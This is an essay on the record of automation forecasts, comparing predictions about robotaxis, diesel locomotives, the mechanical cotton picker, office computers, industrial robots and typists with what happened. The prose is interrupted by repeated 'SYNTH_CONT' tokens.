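Waymo has to prepare each city before it launches there, much as a telephone company could install the same switch in every exchange but had to prepare each town for it. Waymo first maps the streets, then tests with specialist drivers at the wheel. *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (Digital Journal, 2026) gives these as the first steps in the company's plan for Germany. Waymo then removes the drivers, and later opens the service to the public.

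Waymo has become much quicker at these steps. In July 2026, Holt (2026) reported in *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities* that the company would take the human supervisors out of its cars in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver. Three of the four cities had public riders by September 1. Waymo also expands its existing areas quickly. In *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, Lambert (2026) described an October expansion that took a week.

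Getting permission can take longer than the engineering. Mawakana said in February that Waymo sometimes needs only months to go from mapping to paid rides, but much longer where a city or state has no rules for robotaxis. In New York City, Waymo had a permit to test with a person at the wheel, but there were no rules for a driverless service. *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported in August that the company needed the state's approval before it could spread across the Bay Area and Los Angeles and enter Sacramento and San Diego. The area Waymo reports on to the state then grew from five counties to 18, but this shows only where it may operate, and the company said it would expand gradually.

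### The people behind the cars

Driverless cars still need human help. Waymo's remote staff advise its cars in unclear situations, and gig workers earn around $20 for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. California's data show 161,824 stops for remote assistance in the third quarter of 2026, about four for every 100 rides, or one every 206 miles. Brooks had written in January that the cars were thought to need help every few miles. He gave no data for that figure, though the two may not measure the same thing, since a car can presumably get advice without stopping.

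The number of stops per mile didn't change from one quarter to the next. If this continues, the number of remote staff needed will grow at the same rate as the fleet, and empty miles will use labor as well as electricity.

Remote help also creates a kind of failure that human taxi drivers don't have, because cars that run the same software and depend on the same control room can all get stuck at once. On December 20, 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but sometimes they asked a person to confirm first. So many asked at once that the staff fell behind, leaving cars stopped at busy intersections.

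### The setback at Cruise

Cruise was the first company to run a regular robotaxi service in the center of a major American city. In October 2023 a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, and a Cruise car then struck and dragged the victim. Brooks writes that Cruise was "not entirely forthcoming" about its safety problems. California suspended Cruise's permits. General Motors halted the service that year and gave up on robotaxis in December 2024.

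Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) mentions traffic jams and interference with emergency crews as well as the crash, and describes the skeptics as "ultimately validated". That judgment, from January 2024, was premature. Four months later Waymo was giving 50,000 rides a week, most of them in the same state. Claims that automation would arrive gradually looked much more accurate at the beginning of 2024 than they do now.

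### How the verdict changes with the definition

The same history supports opposite verdicts, depending on what a forecaster meant by the arrival of self-driving cars.

| Definition | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The public can ride with nobody at the wheel in one metropolitan area | Reached in October 2020, near Phoenix |
| Anyone can order a driverless ride in San Francisco | Reached in June 2024 |
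| Service in half of the 100 biggest US cities | Probably not before 2028 |
| Most US ride-hailing trips | About 1% |
| Most miles driven in the US | About 0.006% |
| A car that can drive anywhere in any conditions | Does not exist |

A prediction in September 2012 that the public would wait at least ten years for a driverless ride would have been wrong by two years in Phoenix but right in San Francisco, where Waymo opened its service to everyone almost 12 years later. The length of the delay before service began also depends on where the count starts. The Phoenix service came 11 years after Google's project began in 2009 and 25 years after the Navlab trip. These figures treat taxis as the main market. According to Brooks, most people in 2018 still took "self-driving car" to include a family car that would need no driver, and the delay for those cars isn't over.

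The claims that automation would arrive gradually look safest if arrival means that self-driving vehicles drive most miles. Waymo's 200 million miles a year would have to double 13 times to reach half of American driving. That would take until 2034 if the miles doubled every seven months, roughly the rate between May 2024 and early 2026, until about 2039 if they doubled every year, and until about 2052 if they doubled every two years. Adoption usually slows well before it reaches half of a market, so the earlier dates are optimistic, although other companies' cars would also count toward the total.

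The number of cars is another limit. Waymo had about 3,800 in September, and each Waymo car now covers roughly 53,000 miles a year. At that rate, driving half of the country's miles would take about 31 million cars, or almost two years' worth of American new-car sales.

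## Diesel locomotives and the mechanical cotton picker

The diesel locomotive and the mechanical cotton picker were little used for a long time, much like self-driving cars, which still do almost none of the country's driving after decades on public roads. Then diesels went from a tenth of American locomotives to nine-tenths in about 11 years, and machines went from picking a tenth of the cotton crop to nine-tenths in about 16. Claims that automation would arrive gradually are therefore most likely to be wrong in these two cases.

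### From the switching yard to the main line

In a diesel-electric locomotive, a diesel engine runs a generator whose electricity turns the wheels. Builders first demonstrated one commercially in the United States in 1924, according to *Technological Innovations* (Felli and Ortalo-Magne, 1997). A 1923 New York law had created a small market by banning steam locomotives from Manhattan. Churella reports that the Central of New Jersey received the first commercially viable diesel in 1925, for switching (moving cars around a yard). The Burlington put a diesel train into main-line passenger service in 1934.

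Freight was the main market, and diesels reached it last. A reader wrote in American Heritage that the end of steam began in November 1939, when Electro-Motive, a General Motors subsidiary, sent a 5,400-horsepower diesel on an 83,764-mile tour of more than twenty railroads. White replied that orders after the tour were modest. In 1941 diesels did 12% of switching and 7.7% of passenger work, but still hauled almost no freight. The starting delay was therefore about 16 or 17 years.

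The next table gives the diesel share of the fleet. The figures for 1951 and 1955 come from White's counts of steam and diesel engines. Those for 1947 and 1960 come from Yabroff and Kelley's Labor Department bulletin, *Employment and Changing Occupational Patterns in the Railroad Industry*, and include a few locomotives of other kinds. The last column extends the logistic curve that passes through White's two counts.

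| Year | Diesel share of locomotives | Share on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 14% | 14% |
| 1951 | 46% | 46% |
| 1955 | 81% | 81% |
| 1960 | 97% | 97% |

The curve was fitted to the 1951 and 1955 figures, and it also matches the 1947 figure. It is slightly off in 1960, when it puts steam at 3% of the fleet and the true figure was below 1%. On this curve, diesels passed 10% of the fleet at the start of 1946 and 90% at the end of 1956.

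### What the steam builders expected

Samuel Vauclain's 1930 prediction that steam would last until 1980 was not unusual at Baldwin. In December 1937 the company's director of sales said that railroads would end up no more dieselized than they were electrified. By 1960 diesels made up 97% of locomotives, and electric locomotives at most about 2%.

William Dickerman, president of the American Locomotive Company (ALCo), told a railway club in April 1938 that steam was the principal power on the railroads and "will continue to be". Read as a claim about the next ten years, this is "not refuted", because steam locomotives still outnumbered diesels in 1948. The ten-year limit is generous to Dickerman, who plainly meant longer. He also said in 1938 that the possibilities of the diesel were "already fixed and known". That claim about capability proved wrong within six years, by which time Electro-Motive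 had a successful high-horsepower freight diesel.

ALCo's executives based their technical argument on the power of individual locomotives. In the 1930s and 1940s a single diesel unit typically developed no more than 2,000 horsepower, while the largest steam locomotives developed more than 4,000. This comparison was misleading for whole trains because one crew could run several coupled diesels from a single cab, whereas every steam locomotive needed its own crew.

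Churella attributes the misjudgment to careers spent designing and building steam engines. Commercial interest must have played a part too, since these men were selling steam locomotives. But by the early 1930s some of their customers, including Ralph Budd of the Burlington and Julius Kruttschnitt of the Southern Pacific, were interested in replacing much of their steam fleets with diesels. The executives who promised self-driving cars by 2021 were selling the new technology, and they erred in the opposite direction by expecting it too early.

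New orders were a better guide to the shift from steam to diesel than the makeup of the fleet. Felli and Ortalo-Magne report that three-quarters of the locomotives ordered during the Second World War were diesels, but diesels were still only 14% of the fleet in 1947. When ALCo's Joseph Ennis predicted "an expanding role" for steam in late 1945, orders already favored diesels. Wartime orders were an imperfect guide because the government controlled what each builder could make, but they gave several years' warning.

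### Why the railroads changed quickly

Diesels were much cheaper to run. By Churella's account, they were more than three times as fuel-efficient as steam engines. They were available more than 90% of the time, while a steam locomotive spent about half its life being serviced or repaired. Under some conditions a diesel paid for itself in three years. Steam engines used about a hundred gallons of water a mile, by White's estimate, which explains why the Santa Fe, with its desert lines, converted early.

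The way Electro-Motive made and sold locomotives helped as well. ALCo built steam engines in small batches to each railroad's specifications, while Electro-Motive built standard models in large batches at a plant in Illinois that opened in 1935. By 1957, Electro-Motive had 89% of the market.

Diesel makers also had few buyers to persuade, because the largest railroads, called Class I, operated about 90% of the country's track in the 1920s. These railroads also had money, and spent about $4.2 billion on new locomotives between 1946 and 1960. A diesel could pull the same cars over the same track, so interdependence was a smaller obstacle than it had been for the telephone companies, although railroads did need new fueling and repair facilities.

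Felli and Ortalo-Magne suggest another reason. The number of steam locomotives began falling in 1924, the year of the first diesel demonstration, long before there were enough diesels to replace them. In their model, buyers who expect a better machine stop investing in the old kind and work the remaining ones harder. By the time the better machine is cheap enough, the old fleet is small and worn, so the switch is quick. They checked whether stronger locomotives or falling traffic could explain the decline instead, but the fleet's total pulling power had also fallen, and traffic had not dropped before the Depression. However, their theory requires railroads to have foreseen in 1924, from a yard engine, that diesels would replace steam, which ALCo's president denied in 1938. Longer trains, which they also document, may explain much of the early fall.

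Some railroads had reasons to delay switching to diesel. Invention & Technology's *The Diesel Revolution* mentions that many owned coal mines that gave them cheap fuel. By 1960 only three railroads, including the Norfolk & Western, a coal carrier, still ran steam in regular service.

### Firemen and boilermakers

Yabroff and Kelley's employment counts show that locomotive firemen had not disappeared by 1960. A forecaster who knew in 1947 how fast diesels would spread might have expected them to, because firemen tended the fire and boiler of a steam locomotive, and a diesel has neither. The rows for firemen and engineers combine freight, passenger and yard crews.

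| Occupation | 1947 | 1955 | 1960 | Change, 1947–60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firemen | 60,447 | 45,443 | 38,765 | −36% |
| Engineers | 57,286 | 44,026 | 36,217 | −37% |
| Boilermakers | 13,128 | 4,310 | 2,341 | −82% |
| Machinists | 47,357 | 31,621 | 24,699 | −48% |
| Skilled electrical maintenance workers | 10,423 | 15,430 | 13,602 | +30% |

The share of locomotives powered by steam fell from 84% to less than 1%, while the number of firemen per 100 engineers rose only from 106 to 107. Firemen lost jobs at about the same rate as engineers because railroads ran fewer and longer trains.

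Firemen stayed on diesels because their union had bargained for it. A 1937 national agreement, made ten years before diesels were common, required a fireman on most of them. The railroads set out to end the practice in 1959, and after four years of dispute Congress sent the matter to compulsory arbitration. In November 1963 the arbitrators allowed railroads to eliminate about nine-tenths of firemen's positions in freight and yard service, but protected men with long seniority. Diesels had already finished spreading by the late 1960s, which is when a contributor to *STEAM TO DIESEL & WW II DEBATE* (2013), a railroad forum discussion, recalls crew practices beginning to change on a larger scale.

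Boilermakers had no comparable protection. Their number fell by about 12% a year, too fast to come from retirements and ordinary departures alone unless turnover was high, while the number of firemen fell by a little over 3% a year. A 1945 prediction that diesels would remove jobs slowly would have been accurate for firemen but not for boilermakers.

The shop losses were also concentrated in particular towns. In 1946 the Santa Fe had 37 repair shops. By 1961 it had 12, only six of them for diesel locomotives. Nationally, equipment maintenance jobs fell from 370,000 to 184,000. Diesels were the main cause, but the railroads also had fewer passenger cars to repair because they were losing passengers to cars and airplanes.

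### The Rust brothers' picker

Inventors had been trying to pick cotton by machine since at least 1850, and Living History Farm's *Cotton Harvesting* counts more than 1,800 patents over the following century. The bolls on one plant open over several weeks, so a machine has to take the fiber from the open bolls without wrecking the plant or the closed ones. John Rust, who had picked cotton as a boy in Texas, solved this with rows of smooth, wet spindles that turned among the branches and caught the fiber.

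Rust himself made the most alarming forecast. In the mid-1930s, Time quoted him as saying that the machine would do the work of 50 to 100 men and, if it were sold like earlier inventions, would put 75% of the labor population in sharecropping country out of work. Sharecroppers farmed a landowner's plot in return for part of the crop. Rust and his brother Mack, both socialists, promised to soften the effect.

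In 1936 they gave the first public demonstration, at Stoneville, Mississippi. Time's *Picker Problems* describes the machine picking 400 pounds in an hour, about what an average hand picker gathered in four days, at a running cost of $1. Observers guessed that it got between 50% and 75% of the cotton on its first pass, and that leaves and trash would take $3 to $7 off the price of a bale. The field used for the demonstration yielded about three times the national average.

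The Jackson *Daily News* wanted the picker sunk in the Mississippi River along with its plans. Edward Crump, the political boss of Memphis, predicted that Tennessee could pass a law against it. Oscar Johnston, who managed the world's largest cotton plantation, predicted that if the picker succeeded, it would be the "death knell for family-size farms and for tenants". Others doubted it would do well on small plots, hills and thin crops. William Ayres, who ran the local experiment station, said it wasn't a finished machine "but the Rusts are on the right track".

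Ayres was the most accurate. In 1944 the Hopson plantation, near Clarksdale, Mississippi, harvested 28 acres of cotton that Time's *Cotton Milestone* called the first commercial crop produced entirely by machine. The article said the revolution forecast in 1935 had proved "much more evolutionary than revolutionary". In 1946 machines still picked almost none of the country's cotton.

So Rust's forecast was wrong as a prediction of rapid change starting in 1935. But he was describing what would happen once the picker was on the market, and International Harvester did not begin commercial production until 1948. In the twelve states studied in *Better Opportunities or Worse* (Grove and Heinicke, 2003), the amount of cotton picked by hand then fell by about 9% a year from 1949 to 1964, or roughly three-quarters in all. That figure measures cotton rather than people, and the states include California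 and Arizona, which had few sharecroppers. Even so, Rust was about right on the size of the change, which took some 16 years from the start of sales.

### From a tenth of the crop to nine-tenths

The share of the national cotton harvest picked by machine passed 10% in 1951 and reached 90% about 1967, rising an average of five percentage points a year. By the end of the 1960s, machines harvested nearly all of the crop. Heinicke and Grove (2008) date the change by region in *Machinery Has Completely Taken Over*. The next table combines these dates with their earlier estimates of the cost of harvesting a pound of cotton fiber, in cents at 1960 prices.

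| Region | Year machines passed 10% | Years from 10% to 90% | Machine and hand cost, 1949 | Machine and hand cost, 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West | 1951 | 11 | 6.9 and 13.1 | 3.3 and 10.5 |
| Mississippi Delta states | 1953 | 14 | 9.4 and 11.8 | 5.6 and 7.7 |
| Southeast | 1960 | 9 | 11.1 and 10.7 | 8.0 and 8.5 |
| United States | 1951 | 16 | | |

Mechanization took longer nationally than in any one region because the regions started at different times. In the Southeast, the share of cotton picked by hand fell from 90% to 10% in nine years, a decline of about 22% a year. A forecast that machines would take ten years or more to spread would have been right for the whole country in 1951 but wrong for Georgia in 1960.

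Formal estimates made after the war were too low. International Harvester calculated in 1947 that it could sell a total of 7,113 cotton pickers. It raised the estimate to more than 21,000 in 1951 and to 44,480 in 1953, and by 1963 it had sold over 24,000. During the Korean War, a government committee of farm experts expected slow, steady change. The estimate for Arkansas was that machines could pick 10% of the crop by 1955, but they picked 25%.

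The Arkansas estimate was far too low as a percentage but only one year late, since the state passed 10% for good in 1954. When adoption is rising steeply, a forecast that is slightly late will be far too low for a given year, so critics can judge the same forecast good or bad depending on which error they report.

### What growers were waiting for

The Rusts lacked the money to manufacture their picker, and John Rust doubted it was durable enough to sell, according to the Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *John Daniel Rust*. International Harvester announced a production-ready picker in 1942, but the War Production Board refused it a factory the next year. These obstacles explain the wait until 1948, but not why the switch to machines in the Delta took until 1967, when machine harvesting had been cheaper there than hand harvesting in every year from 1949.

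Weeding slowed the adoption of the mechanical cotton picker. Until the late 1950s, workers with hoes thinned and weeded cotton best. A grower who needed those workers in early summer also had them on hand in the fall, and so had less reason to buy a picker. The same kind of interdependence slowed the telephone companies. Dry western fields grew fewer weeds, which is part of the reason California and Arizona adopted the picker first.

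Cotton plants also had to change, as did gins, the machines that separate fiber from seed. Machine-picked cotton carried more trash and moisture than hand-picked cotton, so gins needed new equipment. *Factors Affecting the Efficiency of Mechanical Cotton Pickers in the Yazoo-Mississippi Delta*, a 1954 bulletin from the Mississippi State College Agricultural Experiment Station, covers plant varieties, field layout, weeds, insects and stripping leaves before harvest, as well as the picker's performance. Congress funded much of this work through a 1946 research act, and engineers, plant breeders and growers met every year from 1947 to compare results.

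Higher yields also helped the mechanical picker spread. American growers harvested 273 pounds of fiber an acre in the late 1940s and 475 in the early 1960s, helped by more fertilizer and better seed. A picker costs about the same to drive over a heavy crop as over a thin one, so each pound became cheaper to harvest. Heinicke and Grove estimate that a typical year's fall in machine costs, about 4%, raised the share of cotton picked by machine by nearly two percentage points, while that share rose by an average of 4.3 points a year. Their other estimates of the effect range from one point to almost four.

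Some historians have instead blamed the South's social order, especially paternalism, the custom of planters keeping and looking after tenants in return for loyal, cheap labor. Heinicke and Grove answer that the Delta and the Southeast shared that order, yet the Southeast started mechanizing seven years after the Delta, which started only two years after the West. Their argument is weaker if the threshold for starting is 20% instead of 10%, because both gaps are then about four years. The speed of the change in the Southeast is better evidence against a deep resistance to machines. Paternalism did slow mechanization on some plantations. One account from the period describes planters who would not dismiss families and instead let machines take over as people left.

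### Push or pull

Millions of workers left the cotton fields after the war, including many Black families who moved to northern cities. Rust and Johnston had predicted in the 1930s that the picker would displace workers. The accuracy of their forecasts depends partly on whether the picker drove these workers out or replaced people who had already left.

Planters in the Delta told researchers in 1954 that machines had not displaced a single family. Growers in South Carolina bought 75 to 100 mechanical pickers in 1950 as insurance against a labor shortage while still harvesting by hand. But Mae Bertha Carter, a farm worker, remembered that after the pickers arrived "we was told to leave the farm".

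Economists disagree about why hand picking declined. Willis Peterson and Yoav Kislev attributed 79% of the decline to higher factory wages, which drew workers away, and 21% to machines. Donald Holley, using a modified version of their method, put the shares at 60% and 40%. Grove and Heinicke object that both estimates conflict with what happened to pay. If factories had been drawing workers away faster than growers' need for them fell, growers should have had to pay more. Instead, the rate for picking fell by 31% after inflation between 1949 and 1964, about twice as much as the price of cotton did. Grove and Heinicke conclude that most of the decline came from growers needing fewer workers.

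A lower rate per pound didn't necessarily mean lower daily earnings, because yields rose by about 80% in those years and a picker fills a sack faster in a field with more cotton. Grove and Heinicke account for this by including yields in their estimates. But they measure labor by the quantity of cotton picked by hand, which can't be used to work out how many people left or where they went.

Machines were also only part of what pushed workers out of cotton. Federal programs limited how much cotton growers could plant, and from 1956 to 1958 the Soil Bank paid them to take land out of cotton. In 1958 they took out 4.9 million acres, equal to 29% of the land in cotton in 1956. Peterson, Kislev and Holley compared the effects of factory wages and machines but left out these programs. Grove and Heinicke include them, but they measure the Soil Bank only with an indicator for the years it ran, which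 could also reflect other events in those years.

The rural Black population of the South fell by 21% between 1940 and 1950, when machines picked almost no cotton, so the mechanical picker can't have caused that migration. War work and factory jobs are the likely reasons. After 1950 the pressure to leave grew, which is consistent with falling pay. Even then, an earlier study by Heinicke attributed at most a quarter of Black migration in the 1950s to the picker alone.

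People who feared the mechanical cotton picker in 1936 were right that it would end hand picking, but they expected this too soon and wrongly thought the machine would start the exodus from southern farms. The federal government subsidized the research that made machine harvesting work on those farms, but proposals to pay for retraining or moving the displaced workers never became law.

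## Forecasts of automation for the whole economy

The steam builders and cotton growers were judging one machine in one industry, while other forecasters have tried to predict how computers or robots would affect work in general. These broader forecasts are harder to score because each one combines claims about what the machines will be able to do, how widely they will be used and what will happen to jobs. A forecaster can be badly wrong about the machines' abilities but roughly right about jobs.

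### Computers in the office

In October 1958 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics published *Automation and Employment Opportunities for Officeworkers*, a booklet to help young people choose careers. In it, Paschell and Willis (1958) counted more than 9 million clerical workers, about one American worker in seven, up from one in twenty in 1910. The Census Bureau had installed a computer in 1951, the first private business followed in 1954, and by early 1958 the country had about 1,000 medium and large systems.

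Paschell and Willis wrote that the effects on clerical jobs were "not likely to be extensive for several years". They expected clerical employment to keep growing, though perhaps more slowly, and even file clerks and billing-machine operators to find many openings through the early 1960s. Their main reason was that offices were slow to buy and install computers. A large system cost more than $1 million, or at least $25,000 a month to rent, so managers spent months deciding whether they wanted one, and then had to plan the installation and train staff. Most companies then kept their clerks doing the same work alongside the computer for several months, and sometimes for a year or more, until they trusted it. Meanwhile, paperwork was growing, and many employers bought computers to produce reports they had never had.

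The booklet also relied on turnover to cushion the loss of jobs, since many clerks were young women who left after a few years to marry or raise children. But employers told the bureau that high turnover was one of their reasons for buying computers, so turnover was also helping to cause the losses.

The forecast did well. Manthorpe's *The case of the disappearing secretary* puts the number of American clerical and secretarial workers at around 18 million in 1984, or 18% of the workforce. Their number had grown by about 2.7% a year from 1958, against roughly 1.8% for the workforce as a whole. The clerical share rose by about 0.22 percentage points a year between 1950 and 1958 and by about 0.14 points a year afterwards, so its growth did slow, if the two counts cover the same occupations. Because the forecast gave "several years" rather than a date, the formal verdict is only "not refuted".

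Paschell and Willis also devoted half of the booklet to programmers, who numbered several thousand in the country. *Automation report from 1958* (Economist Writing Every Day, 2022) says they were right to see data processing as a dynamic source of new jobs.

### Herbert Simon's 1985

Two years later Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence research, wrote a chapter on whether machines would manage corporations in 1985. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) quotes it at length.

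Simon predicted that in "much less than twenty-five years" it would be technically possible to substitute machines for every human function in an organization, and that within ten years machines would probably match the brain's ability to solve problems and handle information. Neither prediction came true. Machines still can't do every job in a company in 2026, so the first was at least 41 years too early. Simon was right that eyes, hands and legs would be harder to replace than reasoning.

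Simon based his forecast about jobs on what economists call comparative advantage. He supposed that a computer was 1,000 times faster than a bookkeeper at arithmetic but only 100 times faster than a stenographer at taking dictation. A company would then use its computers for arithmetic and employ fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers, even though the computer was faster at both jobs. Simon concluded that people would move toward maintenance, design, management and personal service, and that "perhaps more of us will be salesmen".

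The argument holds only if computer time is expensive. Suppose a bookkeeper and a stenographer each earn $2 an hour. An hour of computing then replaces $2,000 worth of bookkeeping or $200 worth of dictation. If that hour costs $500, the company saves money by automating only the bookkeeping, but at $50 it saves money by automating both. Simon's forecast therefore depended on both the ratio of speeds and the price of computing, which fell for decades afterward.

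Langlois's second reason for expecting machines to stay narrow is that simplifying a machine's surroundings usually costs less than making the machine flexible. Railroads laid tracks across the continent because that was easier than building an engine that could climb over rocks.

Langlois thinks that the 1960 predictions about work "hold up remarkably well", and the growth of service jobs supports this. But his claim that cash machines had reduced the number of bank tellers was wrong when he wrote it, since the number was still rising in 2002. The strength of Simon's forecast about jobs was that it didn't depend on the forecasts about capability coming true. If flexible machines had arrived on Simon's schedule and kept getting cheaper, the jobs forecast could well have been wrong.

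### The automation scare of the 1960s

In 1961, during a recession, the economist Walter Buckingham wrote that 160,000 unemployed people in Detroit would "probably never go back to making automobiles", partly because of automation and partly because the industry was past its peak. Hunt and Hunt (1983), in *Human Resource Implications of Robotics*, point out that employment at car makers set new records in the mid-1960s and reached an all-time peak in 1978.

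The best-known warning came in March 1964, when a group that included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. They argued that computers joined to self-regulating machinery could produce almost without limit while needing less and less labor, so the government should guarantee everyone an income. They gave no date, and their claim failed on the ten-year rule because the number of Americans with jobs rose from about 69 million in 1964 to about 87 million in 1974.

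Congress set up a national commission on technology and automation that same year, and it reported in early 1966. By then unemployment had fallen to about 4%, from nearly 7% in 1961. The commission concluded that a sluggish economy, not automation, had been the main cause of the unemployment, "to no one's surprise", as Hunt and Hunt put it. It also expected no sharp break in the pace of technical progress over the following decade. This forecast of gradual change was right. By the late 1970s, output per worker in manufacturing was growing by 2.1% a year, which Hunt and Hunt call slow.

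The commission had an easier task than Buckingham because employment had already recovered when it wrote. Both judgments followed the business cycle. Forecasters who wrote during a recession tended to blame machines for layoffs that the next recovery reversed.

Forecasts that extended a slow shift already under way were also accurate over the decade. Time's *Jobs for Tomorrow* reported government and private projections that white-collar workers would make up more than half of the labor force by 1980, up from 43% in 1960. Their share in 1980 was about 52%.

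### Robots by 1990

Engineers were more optimistic than economists about factories. *A 1975 Technology Forecast* (Baudin, 2020) reprints an international poll of production engineers whose median answer was that whole manufacturing plants would be fully automated by 1985. Hunt and Hunt estimated that the United States had about 7,000 industrial robots at the end of 1982. Nearly all of them welded, painted or moved parts.

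The press nevertheless treated a robot revolution as a fact. Hunt and Hunt collected the claims that were circulating:

- Pat Choate predicted that robots and foreign competition would displace 10 to 15 million manufacturing workers and about as many service workers, much of it by the late 1980s. American manufacturers employed 20.5 million people in 1978, so Choate was describing the loss of half to three-quarters of all factory jobs.
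- Cetron and O'Toole predicted as many as 1.5 million robot technicians by 1990, more than all the engineering and science technicians then working in the country.
- *Newsweek* carried an estimate that 800,000 people would be building robots in 1990. The Commerce Department's *National Security Assessment of the U.S. Robotics Industry* counted 1,345 employees in the industry in 1989, about one six-hundredth of that.

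Hunt and Hunt, of the W. E. Upjohn Institute, wanted to replace these figures with sober ones, so they based their job estimates on how many robots manufacturers were likely to sell. They expected between 50,000 and 100,000 robots by 1990, a growth rate of 30 to 40% a year. These robots would eliminate 100,000 to 200,000 jobs and create 32,000 to 64,000. They expected ordinary turnover to cover most of the loss, even in the car industry, and thought the people most likely to suffer were young workers, who would find fewer factories hiring. They forecast that the change would be "an evolutionary rather than a revolutionary process".

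Growth was slower than even this forecast. *U.S. Playing Catch-Up in the Robotics Race* (Los Angeles Times, September 1991) put the number of industrial robots in the United States at 37,000. The number had grown a little over 20% a year since 1982. According to *Record robot sales* (WardsAuto, 1995), the trade association's estimate had reached 53,000 by January 1995. *Robotics industry had a record 2005* (Assembly) gives 158,000 about eleven years later.

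The next table compares the main forecasts for 1990, all reported by Hunt and Hunt, with the year the country reached each number. The years are estimates that assume steady growth between the three counts. Laura Conigliaro was an investment analyst, Paul Aron followed the Japanese industry for Daiwa Securities, and Joseph Engelberger ran Unimation, the largest American robot maker. The Michigan poll surveyed experts, most of them from companies that used robots.

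| Forecaster | Robots expected in 1990 | Year reached |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt and Hunt, low | 50,000 | 1994 |
| Hunt and Hunt, high | 100,000 | 2001 |
| Robot Institute of America | 75,000–100,000 | 1998–2001 |
| Aron | 94,000–95,000 | 2000 |
| Conigliaro | 122,000 | 2003 |
| University of Michigan poll | 150,000 | 2005 |
| Engelberger | 150,000 | 2005 |

The counts are rough. The Los Angeles Times reported that Japan had 176,000 robots in 1991. Little more than three years later, WardsAuto reported that Japan had seven times as many as the United States, or about 370,000. Different definitions of a robot probably explain much of that jump, but no plausible correction would raise the American count for 1990 to 75,000.

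The high end of the Upjohn range is the fair one to check, and it was almost three times too high. Hunt and Hunt tied the low figure to economic growth of about 2% a year and the high figure to about 3.5%, and the American economy grew by about 4% a year from 1983 to 1990. The low figure was reached only about four years late, but it was meant for growth about half as fast.

### Why factories bought so few

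The Upjohn forecast assumed no technical breakthrough. The head of one robot maker had told shareholders in 1981 that the existing technology was already "much more than U.S. industry can readily absorb". Based on their interviews, Hunt and Hunt also expected a shortage of people who understood robots to slow adoption more than any shortage of good robots, but they still underestimated this obstacle.

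Part of the obstacle was the cost of installing robots. Hunt and Hunt quote a 1982 study of the car industry in which a machine-tending robot cost $55,000, but the whole installation cost $125,000. The rest went on design, conveyors, grippers, controls, safety rails, rearranging the floor, training and lost production. In a welding line with twelve robots, the robots made up only 34% of the $2.5 million cost. Halving the price of a robot would have cut the cost of the first installation by 22% and that of the welding line by 17%. Telephone companies had the same problem, because switches were only one part of what they had to change.

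The Commerce Department gives several other reasons. Early American robots were often too complicated, and buyers expected unrealistic gains from them. American factories could hire unskilled and semi-skilled workers for less than a robot cost, while Japan, Sweden and West Germany were short of labor. Much of the machinery in American plants was old and didn't work well with robots. The department also blames labor unions' bias against automation, although a spokesman for the United Auto Workers told the Los Angeles Times that union tradespeople often installed the robots.

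The industry also depended heavily on a few customers. General Motors had 302 robots in use in 1980 and planned to have 14,000 by 1990, with nearly two-thirds of them arriving after 1985. More than a third were to do assembly work, which robots could not yet do reliably. When car sales slowed, GMFanuc, the largest seller of robots in America, lost $90 million in orders from car makers, and its sales fell to a low of $103 million in 1987.

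There were too few robots to have much effect on employment. If each robot eliminated two jobs, 37,000 robots would have eliminated about 74,000. Hunt and Hunt calculated that ordinary productivity growth of 2.1% a year would eliminate 4.6 million manufacturing jobs between 1978 and 1990 if output stayed the same. Robots would account for less than 2% of those losses.

### What robots could do in theory

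Robert Ayres and Steven Miller, also at Carnegie Mellon, had asked 16 companies that used robots what share of the work in 32 occupations a robot could do. They estimated from the answers that robots already on the market could theoretically replace about 1 million of the 8 million machine operators in manufacturing, and that robots with simple touch and vision could replace 3 million. They expected this to take at least 20 years. They thought it conceivable that more sophisticated robots would replace almost all of the operators by 2025.

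Ayres and Miller may well have been right about what robots could do, but their estimate was a poor guide to how many robots companies would buy. At Hunt and Hunt's ratio of two jobs for each robot, the 158,000 robots at work after 2005 were doing the jobs of about 316,000 people. That was less than a third of the jobs Ayres and Miller thought the robots of 1982 could do, even though more than two decades had passed since the survey and robots had improved. The last date they gave has now passed, and American factories still employ millions of production workers. Ayres and Miller had called the outcome they described for that date only "conceivable", so it does not count as a failed prediction.

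The work seems to have lost its caveats as it spread. Breskin's *Industrial Robots* reports that researchers at Carnegie Mellon estimated that only a few million of the 24 million US industrial jobs would remain by 2010. If this is the same project, the date became 15 years earlier and the number of threatened jobs more than doubled. In 2010, American manufacturers alone had more than 11 million employees.

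### Typists and typesetters

Forecasts of office automation gave similar numbers. Science for the People's *Unionized or Computerized* cites a *Business Week* report that some 38 million of the country's 50 million white-collar jobs would "eventually be automated". This forecast can't be scored because "eventually" sets no date. The Bureau of Labor Statistics was making a more definite forecast.

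Since 1949 the bureau has published the *Occupational Outlook Handbook*, a career guide that describes the prospects of each occupation roughly ten years ahead. Pilot (1999) reviewed its first 23 editions. Pilot ran the division that wrote them, so the review is an insider's account, but it includes forecasts that turned out badly.

The outlook for typists changed direction within six years:

| Edition | Outlook for typists |
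|---|---|
| 1957 | Electric typewriters had failed to halt the growth in jobs, and had even stimulated it |
| 1982–83 | Growth about as fast as the average occupation through the 1980s |
| 1984–85 | Slower growth than average through the mid-1990s, with experts divided about office automation |
| 1988–89 | Decline through 2000 |
| 1998–99 | A loss of 100,000 jobs by 2006, the third-largest of any occupation |

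For decades, better machines had made typing cheaper and offices had wanted more of it, and the 1982–83 forecast followed that pattern. The forecast failed when managers and professionals began typing for themselves on desktop computers. By 1988 the bureau was reporting that typists' productivity had already risen dramatically, so it predicted the decline only after the technology behind it was in use. The bureau was also late in projecting a decline for bank tellers.

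Typesetting jobs took longer to disappear. In 1949 the bureau expected the number of hand compositors, who assembled type letter by letter, to decline in the long run because machines were taking over their work. It called the long-range outlook for linotype operators, who ran those machines, "reasonably favorable", but hinted that technology might eventually reduce their numbers. It expected an upward trend for operators of the rival monotype keyboard. All three occupations last appeared in the 1986–87 edition, by which time they had nearly vanished from the industry.

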